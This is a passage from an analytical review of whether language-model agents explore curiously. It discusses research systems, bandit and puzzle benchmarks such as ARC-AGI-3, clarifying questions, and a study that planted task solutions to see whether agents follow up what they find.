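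Amayuelas and colleagues reach the same conclusion about Voyager as about Reflexion, because Voyager doesn't score predictions either. They are right about the design, but they give Voyager too little credit. When it picks its next task, its prompt lists the tasks it has completed and failed and says the next one shouldn't be too hard, so its choice is a rough guess about what it is ready to learn. However, Voyager learns skills, and the requirements cover only improvement in predictions. Amayuelas and colleagues themselves list learning skills among the ways earlier researchers formalised curiosity, so it isn't obvious that it should be excluded here.

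*The AI Scientist* (2024) and AlphaEvolve fall short instead because people supply the problem. The AI Scientist generates and tests research hypotheses. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) places it among systems that pick ideas using automatic ratings, such as diversity or a language model's judgement of what people would find interesting. These ratings differ from expected learning, because a model can rate an idea as very interesting even when it already predicts the experiment's result with high confidence.

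AlphaEvolve searches for better programs. A language model alters some of the best programs found so far, and an evaluator, which the user typically provides, scores the results (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds that AlphaEvolve balances scores against diversity when it selects programs. Neither criterion involves what the system expects to learn. People also do much to frame the question. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve has still produced many record results, so a system can make discoveries without curiosity in this sense when someone can specify how to score success.

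Amayuelas and colleagues give three examples of systems that choose actions based on what they expect to learn from them. In WorldLLM, by Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), the environment is a text game in which a player waters seeds and feeds the plants to animals. A small language model, Phi-3-mini, predicts the result of each action using hypotheses written in its prompt. A second copy of the model rewrites the hypotheses, and the system tends to keep a rewrite that makes the observed events more probable. A third component explores the game and earns a reward for finding events to which the predictor gave a low probability.

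Without hypotheses, the predictor never had the correct result of watering a seed among its top three guesses. With hypotheses, it did so 74% of the time. The figure rose from 0% to 29% for feeding a large animal, reached only 2% for feeding a small one, and fell from 100% to 67% for picking up a single object. Rewarding the absolute form of learning progress, which is the size of the change in prediction error, worked much worse than rewarding the prediction error itself, because the explorer spent most of its time moving around the room. Levy and colleagues caution that the simpler reward benefited from the game's wording, which makes the most complex events the hardest to predict, and they don't expect that in other environments.

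Amayuelas and colleagues present WorldLLM as an example of all four task-driven requirements, but its retention is weak. It revises its hypotheses using only the most recent events, which Levy and colleagues acknowledge can lead to forgetting. When they changed the wording of the game's messages, the hypotheses no longer helped with any of the growing events. The language models make and revise the predictions, but the explorer, a small separate network, chooses the experiments. Its weights do change, and it trained on 3,600 events in each of 400 rounds.

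*SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) relies on a language model even less. It trains agents to explore a dungeon game and a simulated desk with a robot arm. Each agent trains a world model (a network that predicts what will happen next) along with several smaller predictors, and it earns a reward where the predictors disagree, which is a sign that more data would help. Before exploration begins, GPT-4 compares pairs of images and picks the more interesting one, and the researchers turn its choices into a second reward. This reward steers the arm towards drawers and buttons instead of, say, hitting the desk at various speeds. The agent keeps what it learns in the weights of its world model. But the agent isn't a language model, and GPT-4's criteria for what is interesting stay the same throughout.

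AutoDiscovery comes closest to choosing its own questions. It starts with a dataset and no research question, generates hypotheses, writes code to test them, and uses the results to decide where to look next. To measure GPT-4o's belief in a hypothesis, the system prompts it several times to judge whether the hypothesis is true, first without the experimental result and then with it. If GPT-4o answers yes 8 times out of 10 beforehand and once out of 10 afterwards, its estimated belief falls from 0.75 to 0.45 under the formula that Agarwal and colleagues use. Because the estimate has crossed 0.5, the result counts as a surprise, and the search puts more effort into that line of inquiry while still trying neglected ones.

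Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each, AutoDiscovery's search found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. People with postgraduate training in science or engineering were also surprised by about two-thirds of the surprises it found. That share was 15% when the search was rewarded for GPT-4o's opinion of how interesting a hypothesis was, so a measured change in the model's beliefs predicted people's surprise much better than its stated interest did. AutoDiscovery keeps its results in a record of the search, but the model that forms the beliefs doesn't change.

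The table sets out how far each system meets the requirements, judged by its published design.

| System | Predicts the environment and updates | Acts to learn | Retains | Chooses what to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | No | No | Up to three notes, no predictions | No |
| Voyager | No | No, though it aims for tasks within reach | Skills, no predictions | Tasks, under a goal people wrote |
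| The AI Scientist | Not shown | No, it uses ratings of ideas | Not shown | Ideas, within a frame people set |
| AlphaEvolve | No | No, it uses scores and diversity | Programs, no predictions | No |
| WorldLLM | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| SENSEI | Yes | Yes | Yes, in weights | No |
| AutoDiscovery | Yes, for results of analyses | Yes | Results of the search | Questions, within datasets people supply |

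Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in agents whose inner workings are hidden. Their headline claim, that current agents "do not explore curiously", is stronger. It holds for four of the designs above, but it doesn't follow for a commercial coding agent that nobody has put through the tests.

### Whether a fixed function can be curious

The claim that agents explore stochastically leans heavily on the fact that a language model in use is a fixed function from context to probabilities. The trouble is that any learner looks like a fixed function if we describe it at the right level. Let $m_t$ be the learner's state, $o_t$ what it observes and $a$ a possible action. Then

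$$m_{t+1} = U(m_t, o_t), \qquad \text{prediction} = f(m_t, a)$$

When a network trains, $m$ is its weights, $U$ is the training algorithm, and $f$ is the calculation that turns weights into predictions. When a language model works through a session, $m$ is the text in its context, $U$ adds the latest observation to that text, and $f$ is the trained network. In both cases $m$ changes while $U$ and $f$ stay the same.

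Some of the classic curious machines also followed fixed rules. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a robot that chose its own physical experiments by estimating which would most improve its predictions, using a method its designers had fixed in advance. If following a fixed rule ruled out curiosity, this robot would not be curious, and people probably wouldn't be either, unless the rules by which brains learn are always changing.

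Amayuelas and colleagues partly accept this. They say in-context learning could meet the first two requirements but fails the other two task-driven ones, because the agent doesn't choose actions for what it would learn from them, and the improvement disappears with the context. They add that no change of prompt or sampling could fix either failure. AutoDiscovery is an awkward case for this claim. It gets its beliefs by prompting GPT-4o and chooses experiments with tree search, which they elsewhere list among the methods that only vary how a system samples from the model. But AutoDiscovery's search is rewarded for changes in belief, and this required no change to the model's weights.

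A related objection is that coding agents already run commands and read the results, so they must be learning from their environment. Amayuelas and colleagues reply that interaction alone doesn't improve predictions. They cite *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026), which found that agents discover useful information and fail to act on it. The reply is right in principle, but the finding supports it only indirectly, because an agent may predict its environment better after a discovery and still not use what it knows.

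### Using in-context learning to reward curiosity

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, tested whether a frozen predictor could guide exploration. They trained a network to predict observations from its context, froze it, and used its predictions to reward a separate network, the policy, for choosing informative actions. Their main reward, computed at the end of an episode, measures how much each observation helped with everything that came later:

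$$r_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\big[\log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t'}) - \log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t' \setminus t})\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that the frozen network gives to observation $s_{t'}$, $h_{t'}$ is the history before it, $h_{t' \setminus t}$ is the same history with observation $s_t$ hidden, and $T$ is the end of the episode. The agent receives a reward for an observation if hiding it makes the network's predictions of later observations worse.

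They compared this with a reward for surprise, and proved that surprise equals information gain plus noise on average. The crash example can illustrate the noisy TV problem with numbers. Suppose the program had crashed at random half the time in test A, whatever the cause. The agent would then consider both results of either test equally likely, so each test would give one bit of surprise on average. In test B, 0.53 bits of that would be information and 0.47 noise, while in test A the whole bit would be noise. An agent rewarded for surprise would have no reason to prefer test B.

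Elmoznino and colleagues also prove that in environments where chance plays a part and each state depends on the one before, no reward built from a finite number of the frozen network's predictions always equals information gain on average. This is because an observation can help predict the next one without teaching anything general. For example, seeing that the March ledger is open helps an agent predict the next screen but doesn't teach it how the office codes invoices. If the result of an action doesn't depend on the current state, as in a series of separate experiments, the researchers' reward does approach information gain as the episode gets longer.

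They tested the policy on three problems of this simpler kind: estimating an unknown function from measurements that were noisier in some places than others, breaking a secret code in Mastermind, and working out how potions transform stones in a third task. In the function problem, their reward worked as well as training directly on the task's score. The surprise reward did worse than random choice on that problem and on versions of the two games with added noise, while their reward still worked well.

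This is the best evidence against the idea that a fixed function can't be curious. Both networks are frozen once training ends, yet the policy still seeks out informative observations in environments it hasn't seen. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge the work as a step towards acting to learn, but they overstate its limits when they say it shows that the method works only when actions don't change the environment. The proof rules out an exact measure of information gain when actions do change the environment. An inexact measure might still be a useful guide there, though nobody has tested it. Some real work also meets the stricter condition. An agent that starts each debugging test from a clean copy of the program is running separate experiments, whereas one that posts entries to a live ledger changes the ledger each time.

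It is unclear whether the method would work with a general language model. The experiments used predictor networks trained specifically for each problem, and Elmoznino and colleagues note that large general models often match ideal Bayesian predictions poorly. They also point out that in-context learning yields less improvement per observation as the context grows, so a long-lived agent might need occasional updates to its weights.

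### Whether retention belongs to curiosity

Amayuelas and colleagues find four recurring ingredients in the older research: a predictive component, updates from interaction, a reward for improvement, and actions chosen in response to that reward. They added retention as a separate requirement when they adapted the framework to language models. The older systems stored what they learned in their weights, so nobody needed to list retention separately.

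There are good reasons to treat retention as a separate ability from curiosity. The people who chose which families of cartoon monsters to study were showing curiosity during the game, whether or not they remembered any of it a week later. Requiring knowledge to outlast the context window would also give odd results. An agent with a million-token window might investigate a fault all day, choose every test well, and not count as curious because everything it learned stayed in its context. An agent with a smaller window that did the same work and saved its conclusions in a file would count.

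Curiosity is still less useful without retention, since an agent that loses its findings every evening has little reason to investigate anything that won't help it the same day. But it helps to diagnose failures to remember separately from failures to investigate, because better storage fixes only the former, and the latter require a different way of choosing actions.

### Whether curiosity has to be felt

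In people, curiosity usually involves a feeling, such as the arousal in Berlyne's theory, but feeling is not one of the five requirements. Amayuelas and colleagues call their category "computational, not behavioral", meaning that a system qualifies because of how it predicts and chooses, whether or not it experiences anything.

This definition seems the right choice for explaining how an agent learns. Felt interest helps a person learn by directing their attention and keeping them working on a problem. A calculated reward could do the same for an agent, and researchers can check whether it does. They have no comparable test for whether a machine feels interested, because a model trained on human writing can describe fascination fluently whether or not it feels any. The definition leaves open whether such a system has experiences, since an agent could meet all five requirements, and run test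 B, without feeling anything.

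## Whether agents explore and ask questions when a task requires it

Agents often explore because an assigned task requires it, whether or not they are curious. Researchers have tested this kind of exploration more thoroughly than any other, partly because it is easy to score whether the agent found what it needed.

### Trying something new or using what works

Suppose the agent in the accounts office has to chase 100 late-paying customers in turn, and can send each one an email or a letter. Emails bring in the money 50% of the time and letters 70%, but the agent knows neither figure. Researchers call this a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine, because each option is like an arm with an unknown chance of paying out. When the agent tries the method that looks worse, it may lose a payment, but it also learns something it can use on the remaining customers, a trade-off known as exploration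 versus exploitation.

A greedy agent tries each method once, then always uses whichever has the higher average. With probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, its first email works and its first letter fails, so the averages are 1 for email and 0 for letters. Later failures pull the email average down towards 0.5, but the first success keeps it above 0, so the agent never sends another letter. It collects about 49 payments from the remaining 98 customers, when letters would have brought in about 69.

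An $\epsilon$-greedy agent would escape through its random choices, but it keeps making them long after it has enough evidence to stop. A better rule gives each method $i$ a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score}_i = \bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the method's average success so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $t$ is the total number of tries across all methods. If five out of ten emails worked and the only letter failed, email scores 1.19 and the letter scores 2.19, so the agent sends another letter. The letter's bonus shrinks as the agent sends more of them. How much exploration is worthwhile also depends on how much work is left. With one customer to go, the agent should use the method that looks best.

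### Early tests on language models

*Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems, using many different prompts. The prompt described the arms and listed every choice so far with its result, and the models' weights stayed fixed. Bandits are a good first test because they isolate the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, with no map to learn or plan to make. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it was told to reason step by step and given a ready-made summary of each arm's results. The need for a summary suggests that some of the failures came from models misreading a long list of results and so misjudging which arm needed another try.

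Later work tried to separate failures to explore from failures to use what exploration found. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) measures how much reward an ideal player could have collected using only what the model had discovered. It attributes the gap between that amount and the best possible reward to poor exploration, and any further loss to poor exploitation. Of 11 models, only Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro explored better than a random baseline. But in one setting, about three-quarters of the reward that Mistral Large missed was reward it had already discovered how to get.

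In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in models tested on bandit problems and tic-tac-toe. The models had the relevant knowledge but didn't act on it, which the researchers call the knowing-doing gap. The models were also greedy, as in the email example, and tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in the context (frequency bias). Reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning increased exploration and narrowed the gap.

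In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) used a more open-ended task, the game *Little Alchemy 2*, in which players combine elements such as water and earth to discover new ones. Most models did worse than people. The exception was o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers also searched inside a model for quantities that might guide its choices. They found uncertainty and the choice itself in earlier layers, and empowerment (here, roughly, how many new combinations an element would open up) only in later ones. They conclude that models choose before weighing empowerment. The order of the layers is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it, since a quantity can be present in a layer without influencing the decision. If the conclusion is right, long reasoning should help, because a model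 that writes out its thoughts passes through all its layers many times before it acts.

*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) tested exploration and exploitation separately and found that, even then, models were useful for exploring when there were many options with meaningful descriptions. For example, a model that has read many reminder letters can propose a few wordings worth trying when there are too many to test, but that knowledge doesn't help it in a bandit problem with unlabelled arms.

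All of these models are now obsolete, and the results are best read as a record of where agents started.

### Training an agent to use its first attempt to learn

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent little reason to explore beyond the current attempt. If an attempt fails, the algorithm makes its steps less likely, even if they uncovered exactly what the next attempt needed. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed what the agent gets credit for. Their method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three attempts at the same task, always from the same starting point. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection, as in Reflexion, and both the reflection and the record of the attempt go into the context for the next one. An action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ earns

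$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from that step to the end of the same attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole reward of a later attempt $m$, $N$ is the number of attempts, and $\gamma$ sets how much later attempts count. The researchers mostly used $\gamma = 0.6$. Leaving aside any discount within an attempt, a failed first attempt followed by a success worth 1 earns 0.6, and if the success comes on the third attempt it earns 0.36. Under the ordinary method the failed attempt earns nothing. The algorithm also trains the reflections, using the reward from the attempt that follows them.

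The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with about four billion weights, and compared LaMer with the strongest of four ordinary reinforcement-learning methods. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Task | Ordinary training, 1 attempt | Ordinary training, 3 attempts | LaMer, 1 attempt | LaMer, 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes into place) | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
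| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop (finding a product to buy) | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, the LaMer agent does worse on its first attempt and much better by its third, as expected of an agent that gives up some early success to gather information. But in Sokoban the whole board is visible from the start, so the agent's gain must come from learning which plans fail.

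Variety alone doesn't explain the improvement. Before any training, Qwen3-4B produced the widest range of action sequences and solved the fewest tasks. Ordinary training made its behaviour much more uniform. Training with LaMer preserved more of the variety, and the model made better use of it. The agent also did better when its context held only its reflections than when it held the full record as well. With reflections alone, it solved 80.5% of Minesweeper tasks. As in the bandit study, a short summary was more useful than the full record.

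The habit carried over to some unfamiliar tasks. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of household chore in a text game and tested them on two others. The success rate was 58.1% with ordinary training and 81.0% with LaMer on chores that involved cooling an object, and 36.0% and 50.2% on chores that involved moving two objects. Both kinds of chore closely resemble the training tasks, and Jiang and colleagues claim only transfer to similar domains. Their agent explores because exploring led to success during training, and it keeps what it learns about a task only in the context for that task.

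### Games without instructions

The best-known recent test of exploration is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to measure progress towards general intelligence. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it tests four abilities: exploration, modelling how the environment works, setting goals, and planning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. No text explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine the rules the player has already worked out.

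The foundation scores efficiency as well as success. If a typical successful person needs $h$ actions for a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%, but the foundation stops an agent at five times the human count. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last a third. An agent that matches people on the first level of one game in every 13, and clears nothing else, scores about 0.5%.

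When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the top model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The ARC Prize Foundation at first compared agents with the second-best of ten human players and later switched to the median successful player. After it rescored the models in April, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. The claim that people "can solve 100%" of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person finishes them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

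A high score on such a test is better evidence about exploration than a low one. An agent needs all four abilities to win, so failing at any of them, or at reading the grid, produces the same near-zero score. *DiG-bench* (2026) offers some evidence that reading the grid mattered. It rebuilt five of the public games with short strings of text instead of grids, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level without being told the rules. A preview version of the same model had scored 0.40% on the original benchmark. The text games leave out some of the spatial logic, so they may also be easier in other ways.

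The foundation had argued the opposite, that perception was not the limit. It cited Claude Opus 4.6, which went from 0% to 97.1% on one game when researchers at Duke University gave it a hand-built harness. But the harness supplied a strategy as well as the loop, and on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The result shows that the model could read one kind of grid with help, but grids may still have been a serious obstacle elsewhere.

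### From 0.5% to nearly 100%

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed below 1% through the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50%, as rescored in April | Official, same for all models |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Official, same for all models |
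| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Official, same for all models |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

ARC Prize credited Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raised another possible explanation, which is that Anthropic could have trained the model on similar puzzles because the format was already public when it developed Opus 5. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Training on similar puzzles could produce that pattern even if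 Anthropic never had the actual test games, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

Five days after the Opus 5 result, OpenAI reported that the official harness discarded its models' private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old moves, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its explanation is plausible, because an agent that forgets why it took an action will explore badly even if it is willing to explore.

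ARC Prize now reports two scores on ARC-AGI-3, each from a different harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the Standard harness as a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own tools for managing context, including saved reasoning that outsiders can't read. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with its reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, well above its best Standard result.

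Most of the remaining failures on the Standard harness therefore seem to happen because the agent loses track of what it has found. But the harness can't account for the whole rise since July, because OpenAI's best score on the Standard harness alone went from 7.8% to 62.7%. With retained reasoning and compaction, it went from 38.3% to 99.9%, although the first figure is for the public games and the second is for a semi-private set that companies don't see in advance. ARC Prize described the public games as easier than the semi-private set in its April paper, but as harder in its later testing policy.

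Neither harness shows how much the model had practised on similar games before the test. Outsiders also can't fully check how Astra decided what to try, because its saved reasoning is hidden from them. Its visible notes do show it building a compact model of each game, with the objects, their positions and the effects of the controls. In another setup, where Astra could write and run code, it wrote a program for one maze game that checked its predictions against what it then observed. This is at least limited evidence of prediction and updating from interaction, the first two requirements that Amayuelas and colleagues set for curiosity.

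On the Provider Adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. But its efficiency measure counts only moves in the game, so an agent can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score. Astra's best run also cost about $340 a game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game attempted, before bonuses.

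Later results show that Astra was not an exception. ARC Prize's *Results*, as of 22 November 2026, lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2. It doesn't name the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 is close to the Provider Adapter score, so the others can't safely be compared with 62.7%. Not every recent model has the ability, however. Inkling 2 Small, released in November by Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, an older test in which the model infers a rule from a few worked examples, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A model can apparently be good at inferring a rule from evidence it is given without being good at collecting that evidence itself.

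### Asking for what is missing

A player of these games has nobody to ask, but in an office, asking a colleague is often the quickest way to explore. Suppose an agent is 70% sure how to code an invoice, a mistake takes an hour to undo, and a question takes five minutes of someone's time. If the agent guesses, undoing mistakes will take 18 minutes on average, so it should ask. To do that well, it has to notice that its instructions are incomplete, work out which missing fact matters, and use the reply.

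Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, tested these steps on programming tasks, using agents that ran on 2024 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They removed important details from descriptions of real software bugs and gave those details to a simulated user, whom the agent could question. When agents asked questions, they often got the information they needed and fixed substantially more bugs than agents that had only the incomplete description. But the models had difficulty telling complete instructions from incomplete ones, and they tended not to ask unless the prompt encouraged it.

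Choosing the right question can also be difficult. In *QuestBench* (2025), Li, Kim and Wang gave models reasoning problems with one fact missing and a list of possible questions. The best models did well on school mathematics but chose the right question only 40% to 50% of the time in logic and planning problems. They chose wrongly even on some problems they could solve once they had the missing fact. Because the researchers supplied the list and every problem was incomplete, the test leaves out the hardest part of the office case, realising that there is something to ask.

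Both studies used models that are well over a year old, and the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests that newer models may not fail in the same way. The rise doesn't show that they succeed, though, because a player in an ARC-AGI-3 game knows from the first screen that it lacks the rules, while an agent with a plausible but incomplete instruction can carry on to the end without getting stuck.

### Exploring in order to win

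The best agents of late 2026 can explore when a task requires it, at least in games with fixed rules and a definite end. They can find out what the keys do in a game built to be unlike existing ones, which is evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat what they have seen. Training on similar games might explain part of this ability, but people also get better at exploring with practice.

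It's harder to call this curiosity. *ARC-AGI-3* describes goal-setting as finding targets through the agent's "own intrinsic drive", but the official prompt includes the line "Your goal is to win." The agent has to work out what counts as winning, but it doesn't have to decide that winning is worth pursuing or choose a goal of its own.

ARC-AGI-3 can't serve as the test of acting to learn that Amayuelas and colleagues propose, because the informative action is usually also the useful one. A player learns how to win by pressing unknown keys, so a calculating agent with no interest in the game would press them too. The bandit has the same limitation. Suppose the agent could also visit late-paying customers in person, at a cost greater than any debt they owe. An agent that explores only to collect payments would never make a visit, however uncertain it was about the result, while a curious agent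 might want to know what would happen.

The scoring even penalizes such interest. If a person clears a level in 10 actions and the agent takes 12 because it spent two examining a shape that turned out not to matter, its score for the level falls from 100% to 69%. OpenAI notes that models aren't told how they will be scored, so the penalty can't influence them during the test. But training a model to score well would still teach it to leave the shape alone. An agent trained that way might find "suspense 2" when searching the whole ledger for missing refunds, but leave the same account unopened in a month when the books already balance.

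## Whether agents follow up useful things they did not expect

In April 2026, Engländer and colleagues set out to measure environmental curiosity, which they define as recognising and investigating observations that are unexpected but relevant. To find out how often agents pass over something useful, researchers need to know that it was useful and that the agent saw it. The team therefore put a task's answer where the agent was likely to come across it.

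Following up useful surprises is narrower than curiosity in general, because the observation has to bear on the assigned task. Ignoring a file that contains the answer is a failure even for an agent that explores only to complete its task.

### Planting the answer

The method, solution injection, works on any benchmark whose tasks have known solutions. Engländer and colleagues applied it to three. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs such as managing files and processing data, and SWE-Bench Verified of real bugs from software projects. For both, the researchers put the complete solution in the agent's working directory as a file called solution.sh. In AppWorld, an agent runs everyday errands, such as sending messages and managing calendars, by giving commands to simulated apps. The researchers added a command to AppWorld's help page, with a note that it "returns the complete solution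 to this task".

A run counts as a discovery if the planted solution shows up in the output of one of the agent's commands, and as an interaction if the agent issues a command that mentions it, for instance to read or run the file. Each agent made ten attempts per task. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task include an interaction, the probability of at least one interaction in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{interaction@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

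and discovery@$k$ has the same form. For a task on which the agent opens the file in three attempts out of ten, interaction@1 is 0.3 and interaction@5 is about 0.92.

The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, set to reason at length, GLM-4.7, and versions of Command A Reasoning that the researchers had trained further. Most of the team works at Cohere, which makes Command A. The table gives the percentage of single runs with a discovery and the percentage with an interaction. The last column is the second percentage divided by the first.

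| Benchmark | Model | Discovered | Interacted | Interacted, given discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 | 37.1 | 46 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 63 |
| | Command A, trained on similar tasks | 79.7 | 50.3 | 63 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2 | 17.4 | 18 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 53.4 | 5.9 | 11 |
| | Command A, same version | 93.9 | 14.8 | 16 |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
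| | GLM-4.7 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| | Command A, same version | 90.8 | 6.3 | 7 |

The gap between seeing a planted solution and using it was widest on AppWorld, where gpt-oss-120b saw the documentation in 97.54% of runs but used the command in 0.53%. As a result, the planted solutions raised its success rate there only slightly, from 40.5% to 43.1%. Its success rate rose from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench and from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, where it opened the file most often.

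The same model could behave differently from one attempt to the next. gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in at least one of ten attempts on 82.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks and 67.4% of SWE-Bench tasks, but on only 5.3% of AppWorld tasks.

### Whether agents ignore most of what they find

On Terminal-Bench, the fine-tuned Command A and GLM-4.7 each followed up about 63% of the solutions they discovered. Engländer and colleagues' conclusion that agents ignore discovered solutions in the majority of runs, even under the best conditions, is therefore too strong for that benchmark. They report in their summary that agents interact with solutions in 37% to 50% of cases, but those are shares of all runs, including runs in which the agent never saw the solution file. Command A, for example, discovered the file in 79.7% of runs and interacted with it in 50.3%. The conclusion is correct for gpt-oss-120b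 on Terminal-Bench, and for all three models on the other two benchmarks.

The instructions may explain part of the difference between benchmarks. The standard Terminal-Bench prompt required the agent to investigate every file it discovered before starting the main task. The SWE-Bench prompt listed five steps, from finding the relevant code to checking unusual cases, and none involved looking around. The AppWorld prompt required the agent to open the help page first, so the high discovery rate there came more from following instructions than from exploring.

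### What moved the rates

Agents interacted with the solution less often when the prompt did not order them to investigate. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b interacted with it in 23.12% of Terminal-Bench runs. Telling the model to explore the environment before starting raised this to 29.25%, and also telling it to "Be curious" and not to assume that the instructions gave the best approach raised it only to 30.12%. The order to investigate every file raised it to 37.12%. The 23.12% rate therefore best shows how often this model explores unprompted, and the figure in the table partly measures how well it follows an instruction.

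More reasoning helped more than any of these prompts did. On Terminal-Bench, the probability that gpt-oss-120b interacted with a solution it had discovered rose from 17.65% at the low reasoning setting to 36.68% at medium and 45.69% at high. On SWE-Bench, its interaction rate across all runs rose from 0.78% to 17.42%. On AppWorld, it stayed near zero at every setting.

Giving agents a dedicated file editor in addition to a command line made them less likely to interact with what they discovered. The researchers tested this on SWE-Bench with two scaffolds. In SWE-agent, the editor cut gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate after a discovery from 18% to 9%. In Terminus, the rate fell from 18% to 11%, so the researchers' statement that removing the editor "roughly doubles" interaction is right only for SWE-agent. They suggest that an agent with an editor goes straight to using it instead of examining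 its surroundings first.

The paper's claim that the settings that produce the most curiosity also produce the best ordinary performance holds for the prompts but not for the editor. The prompt that produced the most curiosity, an order to investigate every file, also gave the highest success rate on the original Terminal-Bench, 44.5% compared with 40% for the basic prompt. On the original SWE-Bench, the editor raised the success rate of a fine-tuned Command A in Terminus from 34.1% to 40.4%. It also made the model less likely to look at a planted solution, so a developer who chose tools by benchmark score would choose the less curious agent.

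Changing how randomly the model picks its words made almost no difference, which fits the argument by Amayuelas and colleagues that varied sampling is not curiosity. The file's name also mattered little. On SWE-Bench, the interaction rate was 7% when the name, in capitals, labelled the file as the solution to this specific task and included an instruction to read it first, compared with 8.42% when the name was just SOLUTION.sh.

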